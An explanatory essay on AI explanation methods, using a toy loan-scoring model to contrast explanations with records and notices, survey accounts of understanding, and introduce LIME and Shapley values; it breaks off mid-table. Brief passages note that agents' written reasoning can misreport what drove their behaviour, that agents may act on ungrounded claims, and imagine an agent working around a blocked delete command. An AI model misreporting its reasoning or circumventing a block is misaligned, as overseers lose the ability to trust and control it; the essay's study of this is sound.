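# Explanation methods for AI systems: what they can show about why a model behaved as it did

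## What an explanation method is, and how it differs from a record and a notice

An explanation method is a technical procedure for finding out why an AI model behaved as it did. It takes a trained model and something the model did, such as turning down a loan application or labelling a photograph, and returns a claim about what that behaviour depended on. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI.

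Policymakers usually ask for explanations under the heading of "transparency", which also covers records, from which someone can reconstruct what a system did, and notices, from which people learn that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. The three are different, though easily confused. A bank can keep a perfect record of a decision and warn the customer beforehand that a computer will make it, without anyone at the bank knowing why the computer turned the customer down.

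### Why a model's numbers do not explain it

A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, one for each input feature (an item of information such as an applicant's debt or a single pixel), and produces an output such as a score, a label or the next word. Its parameters are fixed numbers that determine how strongly each quantity in the calculation counts towards the next. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the parameters are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Starting from random values, the procedure compares the network's outputs with examples of what they should have been, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. When the trained network processes an input, it computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the output. The activations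 change with the input, while the parameters stay the same.

Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read each parameter exactly, compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly, and alter any part of the network and observe the effect. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Yet researchers typically do not know how a network performs its task, because its way of doing so developed during training and nobody designed it.

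A very small case shows where the trouble comes from. Take a lender whose model has two input features: A is 1 if the applicant has a stable job and 0 if not, and B is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 if not. The model computes

score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB

and the lender approves any application that scores at least 50. Only four kinds of applicant exist.

| Stable job (A) | Low debt (B) | Score | Decision |
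|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | approve |

Here the parameters do explain the scores, because there are only four and anyone can see what each one is for. The 30, for instance, is a bonus for having both a stable job and low debt.

Now suppose the lender trains a small network to calculate the same score. The network might produce the bonus with one internal unit that computes h = max(0, A + B − 1). The value h, called an activation, is 1 when A and B are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so 30h equals 30AB. A second training run could instead produce h = max(0, 2A + 2B − 2) and a multiplier of 15. Both networks give every applicant the same score, but their parameters differ, and a reader can't interpret the 15 without working out how the rest of the network uses it. With one internal unit, a reader can do this by hand in a minute.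 With billions of parameters, any of which may contribute to thousands of unrelated behaviours, reading the numbers doesn't show why the model behaved as it did.

### What the European guidelines ask for

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) distinguish between explanation, record and notice. They were written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body set up by the European Commission. Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements, and the group divides it into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, the development process and the system's decisions. Explainability is the ability to explain the system's technical processes and the human choices around them, in a form that suits whoever is asking. Communication means that people know they are dealing with an AI system and have some idea of its abilities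 and limits.

Another part of the guidelines lists "explanation methods" among the technical means to trustworthy AI, alongside testing and validation. So explainability is a goal in this scheme, and explanation methods are one way to reach it. The group called explaining neural networks an open challenge, because training leaves the parameters at values that are hard to connect with results. It also mentioned a system that could mistake a school bus for an ostrich after small changes to the data.

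In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI listed "Traceability & Auditability" among the technical methods, next to "Explanation (XAI research)", and warned that traceability can tell us how a system's decision came about but not always why the system reached it. The final text moved traceability to the transparency requirement and replaced the warning with a more hopeful claim, that documentation makes it possible to identify the reasons for an erroneous decision. The draft was better on this point, because the claim is only sometimes true. A good record will reveal that a clerk typed the wrong figure or that the lender ran last year's model by mistake. If the fault lies in something the network learned in training, the record will contain the error but not the reason for it.

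After a trial of the guidelines' checklist in the second half of 2019, the group turned the requirements into questions that organisations can ask themselves, and published them in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Six of the questions cover traceability. They include whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a given decision and which model or rules led to it, whether it logs the decisions, and whether it keeps checking the quality of inputs and outputs. Under communication, the group asks whether users know that they are talking to a machine, and whether anyone has told them about its purpose, error rates and risks.

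The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks two questions about explainability: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys them to see if they understand. Neither question concerns whether the explanation was true, so a lender that gave soothing but false reasons could answer yes to both, and its survey results might even be excellent. The group's glossary defines a "user" as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, and a "subject" as someone on the receiving end of a decision. In lending, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject. Both questions therefore leave out the applicant, although the group's introduction to them insists that affected people must be able to understand decisions in order to contest them.

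Other official texts separate these three ideas differently or hardly separate them. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the 2019 guidelines, the EU's AI Act and several technical standards. At least two of the researchers read each document against a common list of criteria, and a larger group settled disagreements. They found that writers often use "explainability" and "traceability" interchangeably, and that no two of the seven documents share a fully compatible idea of transparency. They also observed that an organisation can use separate measures to tell users they are dealing with an AI system, explain to an auditor how inputs become outputs, and open up its training data. The practical reason for keeping three words is that an organisation that has done one of these things may not have done the others.

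### What goes in and what comes out

To pin down an explanation method one has to state which model it addresses, which behaviour, and what access to the model it needs.

It isn't always obvious what counts as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate a language model, which only returns probabilities for the next piece of text, from the system around it, which picks a word, runs the model again, and may call on search engines or other software. Much research explains models, although people interact with systems. The same distinction applies to the lender, whose formula is the model and whose threshold of 50 is a policy that somebody there chose. "Why did this applicant score 30?" is a question about the formula alone, while "Why did the lender refuse?" also involves the threshold. The answers differ because the stable job accounts for 20 of the 30 points, but debt kept the applicant from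 getting the loan.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, sort methods by whether they need only inputs and outputs or also access to the model's internals. Someone with only outputs can submit altered applications and see how the score changes. Someone with more access can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For our applicant, the gradient with respect to B is 10 + 30A, or 40. A researcher with access to activations can read or overwrite the internal unit h. With the training data, one can investigate which past examples shaped the model, for instance by retraining without some of them. The lender's own engineers may have all of this access, while an outside critic usually has only outputs, and sometimes not even those.

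An explanation method has to produce a claim that could turn out to be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of a proper explanation of a network, and the requirement is also useful for judging explanations in the looser sense of the word. "The model weighed your circumstances carefully" fails because it is compatible with any result. Anyone who can run the model can test the claim "With low debt and the same job, the applicant would have scored 70" by setting B to 1. A deliberate change made to see what follows is called an intervention. Interventions work on internal states as well. In the first of the two little networks, if an engineer forces h from 0 to 1 without changing the applicant's data, the score rises from 30 to 60 and the lender approves. That is evidence about the mechanism. Most of the shortfall came from the missing bonus, since low debt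 by itself is worth only 10 points and would have left the applicant at 40, still refused.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the output depended on, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused the loan because their income was too low. Most people would accept that, since lenders do care about income, but income is not an input to this model, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation of a large network may be a diagram of several hundred interacting parts that convinces nobody because nobody can follow it.

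Faithfulness can also be more or less strict. The lender's software might contain no formula, only a stored table with the scores 10, 20, 30 and 70. Saying that the model adds a bonus of 30 points would then predict every output correctly but misdescribe the process, because the software never adds anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and use explanatory faithfulness only for accounts whose intermediate steps match the model's own. The applicant has little reason to care about the difference, but it matters to an engineer told to halve the bonus, because the table contains no bonus to halve. How much of the process someone must grasp to understand a model is a separate dispute, with a literature in the philosophy of science.

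### One decision or the model's habits

Some methods explain a single decision (local explanations), and others explain how a model behaves in general (global explanations). The two can differ widely, as the lender's model shows. Low debt adds 40 points for an applicant with a stable job (70 instead of 30), but only 10 for an applicant without one. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, low debt adds 25 points on average, which describes the model's overall behaviour but not the effect for any individual applicant. The average also depends on the population. If nine in ten applicants have stable jobs, it rises to 37 points, even though the model is unchanged.

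A general statement can be correct and still mislead a person about what to do. "Lower debt raises your score" is true for every applicant, but an applicant without a stable job who pays off her debts goes from 10 points to 20, and the lender refuses her again. The reverse mistake is to conclude that the model relies mainly on debt because debt decided one refusal.

Chaduvula and colleagues found this gap when they studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as search or a booking system. They took agent runs from two sets of test tasks, one of them airline customer service, and had a second language model, which was not given the outcomes, label the types of mistake in each run. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs, and runs with this mistake had a 49% lower chance of success. Attribution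 methods, which score how much each factor contributed, could detect such patterns across many runs but could not reliably show which mistake had caused a particular run to fail. To find that mistake, the researchers had to examine the run itself.

### The refused applicant

The lender's log for the refused applicant might contain the date and time, the model version, the inputs A = 1 and B = 0, the score of 30, the threshold of 50, and the outcome. This record is complete, and the lender can use it to prove that this model produced this result from these data. But "30 is below 50" only restates the refusal in numbers. The log doesn't show what the outcome would have been with other inputs, because it records only what happened.

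In a notice, a lender might tell applicants that an automated system assesses their applications, that it uses information about employment and debt, that it makes some mistakes, and that they may ask a member of staff to look again. This is useful information, but the lender could have written it before this applicant applied. The mention of employment and debt can't explain why the lender approved some applicants and not others, because it is the same for every applicant.

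The explanation is that the refusal depended on debt. If B had been 1 and everything else the same, the score would have been 70. Finding this out requires running the model once more, because neither the log nor the notice shows it.

With a formula this short, the log and the formula together amount to an explanation, because the applicant can do the sum herself. If the model had a billion parameters, having them and the log would bring her no closer to an explanation.

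The explanation also does not make the log unnecessary. Suppose the applicant's debt is in fact low and a data supplier confused her with someone of the same name. The claim that the refusal depended on B = 0 is still faithful to the model, but the lender has wronged her. Finding out where the 0 came from means following it back through the records. This is close to how the High-Level Expert Group on AI defines traceability in ALTAI, as the ability to track a data input through every stage up to the decision. An explanation method also needs the record, because nobody can re-run the case without the exact inputs and model version. Only the notice tells the applicant that a machine assessed her, and if she does not know that, she has no reason to ask for a log or an explanation.

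### Borderline cases

Model documentation can be a record or an explanation. A description of the training data, the network's design and its measured accuracy is a record. If the lender publishes its four-parameter formula, its documentation contains a full general explanation. A sentence such as "the model gives considerable weight to debt" falls in between, because it may report a test of the finished model or only what the developers hoped for when they started. A trained network may not behave as its developers hoped, so it is worth asking how the writer knows. Publishing a trained network's parameters gives outsiders the access they need to run explanation methods but, for the reasons above, does not itself explain the model's behavior.

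Saved transcripts of AI agents are harder to classify. A transcript, or execution trace, lists in order the user's request, often the agent's written reasoning, the calls to tools and what the tools returned. It looks like an account of why things happened, and it is often too long for anyone to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for condensing it. The procedure splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, whether the agent's own notes and tool inputs support that, and whether anything returned from the outside world supports it. These three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, and in four of them behaviour and evidence disagree. In the most interesting of the four, "ungrounded", the agent proceeds as though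 it had established something that nothing in the trace establishes.

The procedure's reports matched a person's independent annotations of a sample of 32 traces on about 90% of the items for one type of agent and 84% for another. When the same language model filled in the same form for the first type in a single pass, it matched on only 7.5%. For a third agent, whose traces consist mainly of its own reasoning without explicit tool calls, the procedure's agreement with the human version was 64%.

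Vineis and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful, meaning faithful to the trace, which is a weaker property than faithfulness to the model. If a step is labelled "ungrounded", a reader learns that the agent acted without recorded evidence, but not whether the model had the fact from its training or made it up, because the trace is the same in either case. The procedure therefore produces a better record than the raw file, with checkable claims about what the agent did and what information it had been given, but it doesn't show what the action depended on. The agent's written reasoning doesn't establish this either. Chaduvula and colleagues judge such reasoning "necessary but insufficient" because it is the model's report about itself and can differ from what actually drove the behaviour. A transcript becomes material for an explanation once somebody intervenes on it, for example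 by deleting a tool's reply and rerunning the agent from that point to see whether it still does the same thing.

The last borderline case comes from the guidelines themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on AI concedes there, and again in ALTAI, that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black boxes" other measures may be required, and the group names traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. In 2019 it called these "explicability" measures, after a broad ethical principle of openness. ALTAI calls them "other explainability measures", which is unfortunate because it suggests that a log is a kind of explanation. The allowance is sensible as a rule about what to demand of organisations. If nobody can explain a refusal, good records and an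 outside auditor are much better than nothing, though the applicant still does not learn why they were refused.

Auditability differs from the others in that list because an auditor who may run the system can do more than read files. The auditor can use outputs-only methods on any black box that answers queries. Four queries are enough to map the lender's two-feature model completely. With forty yes-or-no features, a complete map would take more than a trillion queries, but an auditor can still take one refused applicant and flip each feature in turn, which takes forty. This method misses refusals that are reversed only when two features change together. The applicant with neither a stable job nor low debt scores 30 after one flip and 20 after the other, and the lender refuses her both times. To find the change that would have got her the loan, the auditor has to flip both features at once.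 In a model with forty features, there are 780 such pairs to try.

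## What it means to understand a model's behaviour

Suppose an auditor has tested a loan model by changing its input features, one or two at a time, and can now tell most refused applicants what would have got them the loan. The auditor still doesn't know how the model arrives at its scores. Whether the auditor understands the model depends on what understanding is. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have given several accounts, and an explanation method can succeed by one and fail by another.

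### From prediction to mechanism

On the least demanding account, someone understands a model if they can predict what it will do with inputs they have not seen it handle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should compress what it explains, so that many outputs follow from a few statements. "The lender approves people who have both a stable job and low debt" compresses four decisions into one line. If the decisions followed no pattern, nobody could compress them and there would be nothing to understand. Compression is not enough, though, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

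Being able to predict a model's behaviour is not enough to understand it either. A loan officer may notice that the model refuses nearly everyone from a certain street and use this to predict its decisions well, although the address is not among the model's inputs. The model refuses these people because they happen to have high debts. If they pay off their debts, her predictions will fail and she won't know why.

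On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first, with other influences held fixed, would change the second. To explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed had its causes been different. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, groups interventionist theories with others that define a cause by what the effect depends on. By Woodward's standard, debt is a cause of the refusal but the street is not, because moving an applicant to another street, with the same job and debts, would not change the decision. The auditor can establish this without looking inside the model, and so understands the model's behaviour in Woodward's sense, at least for the changes the auditor tried.

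Researchers who study the insides of networks also want to know the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a proper explanation is a continuous chain of causes from input to output. Correlations do not meet this standard, nor do statements of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", and the auditor does not meet it either. The standard may also be the wrong one for some questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, much as physicists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

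Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes another standard, simulatability. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The lender's formula passes easily. Lipton argues that the type of model does not determine whether it meets the standard. A linear model only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but with thousands of features it can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. If it has twenty levels of questions, a person can follow any one decision by answering twenty of them, but the whole tree may have over a million endpoints, too many to take in.

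A person can also do the sum and understand very little. A clerk who didn't know that A stands for a job and B for debt could still work through the lender's formula and arrive at 30, but couldn't explain the result to the applicant.

### Why this and not that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

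Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture a fly and not a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs instead of eight. Bees also have six legs, so if the user asks why it chose fly and not bee, the answer has to mention the missing stinger, or that there are two wings instead of four. If a method returned the same list of "important features" for both questions, that list would not properly answer either one.

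*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) sets out Miller's formal definition, in which the question pairs the fact with the foil, ⟨φ, ψ⟩, and the answer pairs the actual cause with its alternative, ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩. For the refused applicant with a stable job, the question is ⟨refused, approved⟩ and the answer is ⟨B = 0, B = 1⟩.

The contrast can also be between two people or two times, and then the right answer may change. Suppose the lender's threshold was 30 last year, and the same applicant got a loan with the same job and debts. If she asks why she was refused this year and not last year, her debt can't explain the difference, because it hasn't changed. She was refused this time because the lender raised the threshold. Both explanations of the refusal are true, but a lender that gave only the one about debt would be hiding its own part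 in the decision.

A contrastive answer is usually easier to find than a full list of causes, because it only has to cover what differs between the two cases. But people often don't state the foil, the case they are comparing against, so whoever answers has to guess it. Miller also allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better, if the aim is to win someone's trust so that they act in some positive way. A lender could use that argument to defend almost any reassuring letter. The way people explain things to one another is a good guide to the form an explanation should take, but not to whether it is correct.

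### Different people, different questions

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks knowledge they need. To identify what each person needs to know, he uses three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 for studying anything that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why that suits its surroundings, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. Zednik applies these four questions of what, why, how and where to a bank's loan-risk system.

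| Question | What would answer it | Who mostly asks |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Which outputs follow from which inputs | The teller who enters the data |
| Why does it do that? | The regularity in the world that the outputs follow | The officer who decides, the applicant, past customers whose data trained the system, the regulator |
| How does it do it? | The intermediate states and steps | Developers |
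| Where does it happen? | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Hardware engineers, and sometimes people who care which country holds their data |

"Why" has an unusual meaning here because the answer can lie in a model's surroundings, as Zednik illustrates with a story that is probably apocryphal. A network learned to label photographs of tanks correctly as friendly or enemy. But the photographers had taken all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Anyone who wants to know why it labels a tank "enemy" has to look at the photographs and the weather in them rather than at the network's parameters. Zednik concludes that, for many of the people around a model, transparency means looking at the model's surroundings rather than its workings.

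He assigns questions to people a little too neatly. To show what developers need, he imagines that the loan system has formed an internal category roughly like "foolhardy", into which it puts an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. This answers a "how" question, but the applicant would surely want to hear it too, since she would dispute being put in that category.

People who ask the same question may need different degrees of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough for someone who wants to monitor or steer a model, but not for someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe. Judging which explanation of a model is best therefore requires knowing what it is for, though its purpose does not affect whether it is true.

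### Same answers, different steps

Two programs can reach the same answer in very different ways. Suppose two small programs both read the sum 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right and return −1. One works out the inner brackets first, while the other keeps a running total, dropping the brackets and switching plus and minus signs where necessary.

| Step | Inner brackets first | Running total |
|---|---|---|
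| 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 2 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

The programs agree on every sum of this kind, so a description of either one predicts the other's answers and is behaviourally faithful to both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define explanatory faithfulness by how closely the intermediate values sᵢ that an explanation gives for each layer i match the model's activations xᵢ over a given range of inputs. Just after reading the 3, the bracket program has a subtotal of −1 and the running-total program has 6, so a description of one is explanatorily unfaithful to the other.

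Suppose an engineer adds 1 to the stored value just after the program has read the 3. In the bracket program, the stored value changes from −1 to 0, the next step gives 7, and the answer falls from −1 to −2. In the running-total program, the stored value changes from 6 to 7 and the answer rises from −1 to 0. An engineer who relied on the wrong account would therefore change the answer in the wrong direction.

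Zednik describes a study in which Hupkes and colleagues tested which of the two strategies a network had learned. They trained a second network to read a value from the first one's activations after each symbol, then compared that value with the one each strategy would have at that point. The values fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this technique offers no obvious way to intervene on the network, which makes it weaker evidence about the mechanism than changing an activation and seeing how the answer changes.

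*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing an explanation with a network layer by layer is not general enough. A designer can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer, and some mechanisms run across several layers. The paper proposes that an explanation should contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct what each component does, within a tolerance the user sets. This excludes useless descriptions such as "this part is a mathematical function", which is true of every part.

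### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that when scientists use models to learn about the world, the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city. People learn the same thing from it whether a person or a computer moves the coins, and whichever programming language is used. What they learn does depend heavily on whether there is evidence that people's preferences influence where they move. That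 evidence came only years later and was limited.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One detects melanoma from pictures of skin, and decades of medicine link a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, called deep patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient. The third guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it identified which was which with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its developers offered this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles. The melanoma network helps people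 understand its subject, deep patient helps somewhat, and the face network hardly helps. Since all three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity accounts for the difference.

Sullivan's comparison shows that a model's link to the world matters. To show that opacity doesn't matter, she would have to vary the opacity while keeping the link fixed, and her comparison of the three networks doesn't do that. Judging the link also takes some knowledge of the model. The complaint against the face network, for example, depends on knowing that it picks up on grooming. Sullivan accepts this. She says that scientists need a high-level picture of what a network relies on, which they can get from saliency maps (images that highlight the regions that counted most), and that their understanding is "quite limited" if they know only its inputs and outputs.

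Sullivan's conclusion also depends on how much "understanding" requires. A dermatologist with a well-tested network can know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer and that the network detects it. If understanding requires being able to explain the connection, she also needs to know which aspects of the appearance matter, and when the network has found a new pattern, that information is inside the network in a form she can't read. Sullivan's claim is therefore doubtful if understanding requires explanation, though it is safe if it doesn't. She has since qualified the claim, arguing in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the more serious the consequences of error, the more transparency people need about a model's inferences.

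Sullivan concedes that opacity can prevent people from understanding the model itself, which is what needs explaining when an applicant asks why a model refused her. Sullivan's point still applies to the next question the applicant might ask, whether debt predicts who will repay. The explanation "The model refused you because of your debt" can be faithful to the model even if debt does not predict repayment.

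### Whether a simplified explanation must be false

An explanation that is simpler than the model will usually disagree with it somewhere. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", and that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never demanded strict truth. Scientists deliberately distort what they describe, a practice philosophers call idealisation. For example, physicists calculate a pendulum's swing as if there were no friction, and the result is useful because friction hardly affects the timing. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a network might give real understanding without matching every output or following the same steps as the network.

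The lender's model shows when this defence works. Replace the formula with a simpler rule that has no bonus for having both a stable job and low debt:

score = 10 + 35A + 25B

For the four kinds of applicant, the rule gives scores of 10, 35, 45 and 70, where the model gives 10, 20, 30 and 70. Two of the scores are wrong, but with a threshold of 50 all four decisions are right. The rule also correctly shows what would have got an applicant the loan, so its errors are harmless for that purpose. But if the lender lowers the threshold to 40, the rule approves the applicant with a stable job and high debt, whom the model still refuses.

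A distortion can therefore be acceptable for one question and misleading for another, and somebody has to know when it misleads. Physicists know when friction matters, but an applicant who receives a simplified explanation usually cannot tell what it leaves out. Sullivan aims to separate idealisations from explanations that deceive, and in some cases this is easy. Telling this applicant that her income was too low is not an idealisation, because the model does not use income and so the statement simplifies nothing.

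### Whether interpretability is the wrong demand

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widely accepted premise of these disputes, that there is a black box problem and that it is important. Lipton's survey gives her some support, although he was trying to clarify the demand for interpretability rather than dismiss it. He found that researchers rarely defined "interpretability" and had many motives for wanting it, some of them in conflict. Often they wanted something else, such as confidence that a model would work in a new setting or that it would not discriminate. It seems reasonable to reply that they should check for those things directly. For example, a regulator who suspects that a model marks down foreign-born applicants can submit pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth.

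This is good advice, but the regulator's check is itself an intervention, and its result is a claim about what the output depends on. Such a claim is already an explanation on Woodward's account. The argument therefore counts against insisting on looking inside every model, but much less against explanation methods in general.

Direct checks also find only what somebody thought to check. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have received less care and the prediction would have become false. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the prediction, but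 any doctor who saw that the model counted asthma as lowering risk would have been alarmed. Krishnan is right to be suspicious of demands that a model be "interpretable" when nobody says which question they want answered, but some important questions only occur to people after they have seen an explanation.

### Causes, reasons and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because someone designed them that way for a purpose. If someone asks how come the lender's model refused the applicant, we can answer that her debt was high. If they ask what the refusal was for, we have to talk about the lender, who wants to avoid bad loans, because the formula has no goals of its own.

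Miller also draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who takes a person's reasons to be the beliefs and desires they acted on. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because she believes he won't repay and she wants to avoid the loss. Growing up in a family that distrusted borrowers may also be a cause of her decision, but it isn't one of her reasons if she never considered it. A justification, by contrast, shows that a decision was a good one, even if nobody thought of that justification at the time.

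People very readily ascribe reasons to behaviour. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. So the fact that an AI agent's behaviour looks motivated is weak evidence that the agent has a motive.

Suppose an agent deletes a file, and a developer says it did so because it believed the file was a duplicate. This implies at least that something inside the model represented "duplicate", which is a stronger claim than that the deletion depended on, say, the file's name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three tests for such a representation. First, the model's activations must carry information about whether a file is a duplicate. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it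 makes the model do worse at the task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent a file. If a researcher copies the "duplicate" pattern into the model while it is handling a unique file, the model should become more likely to treat that file as a duplicate.

A pattern that passes all three tests is a representation, but it may not be a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment on a language model in a setting that rewarded even numbers. The researchers shifted one of the model's internal states in the direction that corresponded to changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an English description of that state. The model's outputs changed, and the researchers took this as evidence of what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that it shows only that the state influences the choice. The state could equally be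 a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because all three would respond to the shift in the same way.

A further experiment could separate some of these possibilities by keeping the altered state and telling the model to score as low as possible. If the model has something like the belief that even numbers lose points, it should now choose even numbers, because the same belief would serve the new aim. If it has only acquired a tendency to write odd numbers, it should keep writing them.

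To say that the agent *intended* to delete the file is to claim even more. On Malle's account, an intention requires a desire and a belief that the action will satisfy it. Heider's test was whether someone who meets an obstacle tries another way. Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. A developer could apply this test by blocking the agent's delete command. If the agent then overwrites the file with blanks, its goal was probably to get rid of that file. If it compresses other files instead, its goal was probably to free disk space.

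## Scoring the inputs: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

The most widely used explanation methods give each input feature a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to one output. For a loan application, the result is a short list, such as "stable job +20, debt −40". For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap in which each pixel's colour shows its score. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three of the best-known methods, and each defines "contributed" differently.

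### LIME: imitating the model near one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. The procedure first describes the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally it fits a surrogate to the model's outputs, normally a weighted sum of a few features. The chosen surrogate g is the one that minimises

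Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the model, x is the original case, and z runs over the altered copies. D measures distance, σ sets how fast the weights fall off, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The lender's model has only four kinds of applicant, so there is no need to sample. Take the refused applicant with a stable job and high debt (A = 1, B = 0). Suppose she has weight 1, an applicant who differs from her in one feature has weight 1/4, and one who differs in both has 1/16. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

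5.2 + 26A + 34B,

which makes debt more important than the job. This surrogate gives her 31.2 points, close to the true 30. It gives the applicant who differs in both features 39.2 points instead of 20, but that error counts for little because the weight is so low.

If the neighbourhood is widened until all four applicants count equally, the best fit becomes 2.5 + 35A + 25B, and the job is more important. The model and the applicant are the same, and only σ, which whoever runs LIME has to choose, has changed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling adds further uncertainty in larger models.

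LIME has nevertheless exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that no selection of image patches will reveal, for example, that a model labels sepia photographs "retro". And if the model is highly irregular even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well, though the user can measure how bad the fit is.

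### Shapley values: sharing out the difference

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among people whose contributions depend on one another. The same rule can divide a model's output among its input features. The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference input such as an applicant with neither a stable job nor low debt, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's share is the change in output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders because the change can depend on the order.

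The approved applicant (A = 1, B = 1) scores 70 and the baseline (0, 0) scores 10, so there are 60 points to share out.

| Order | Stable job | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Low debt first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

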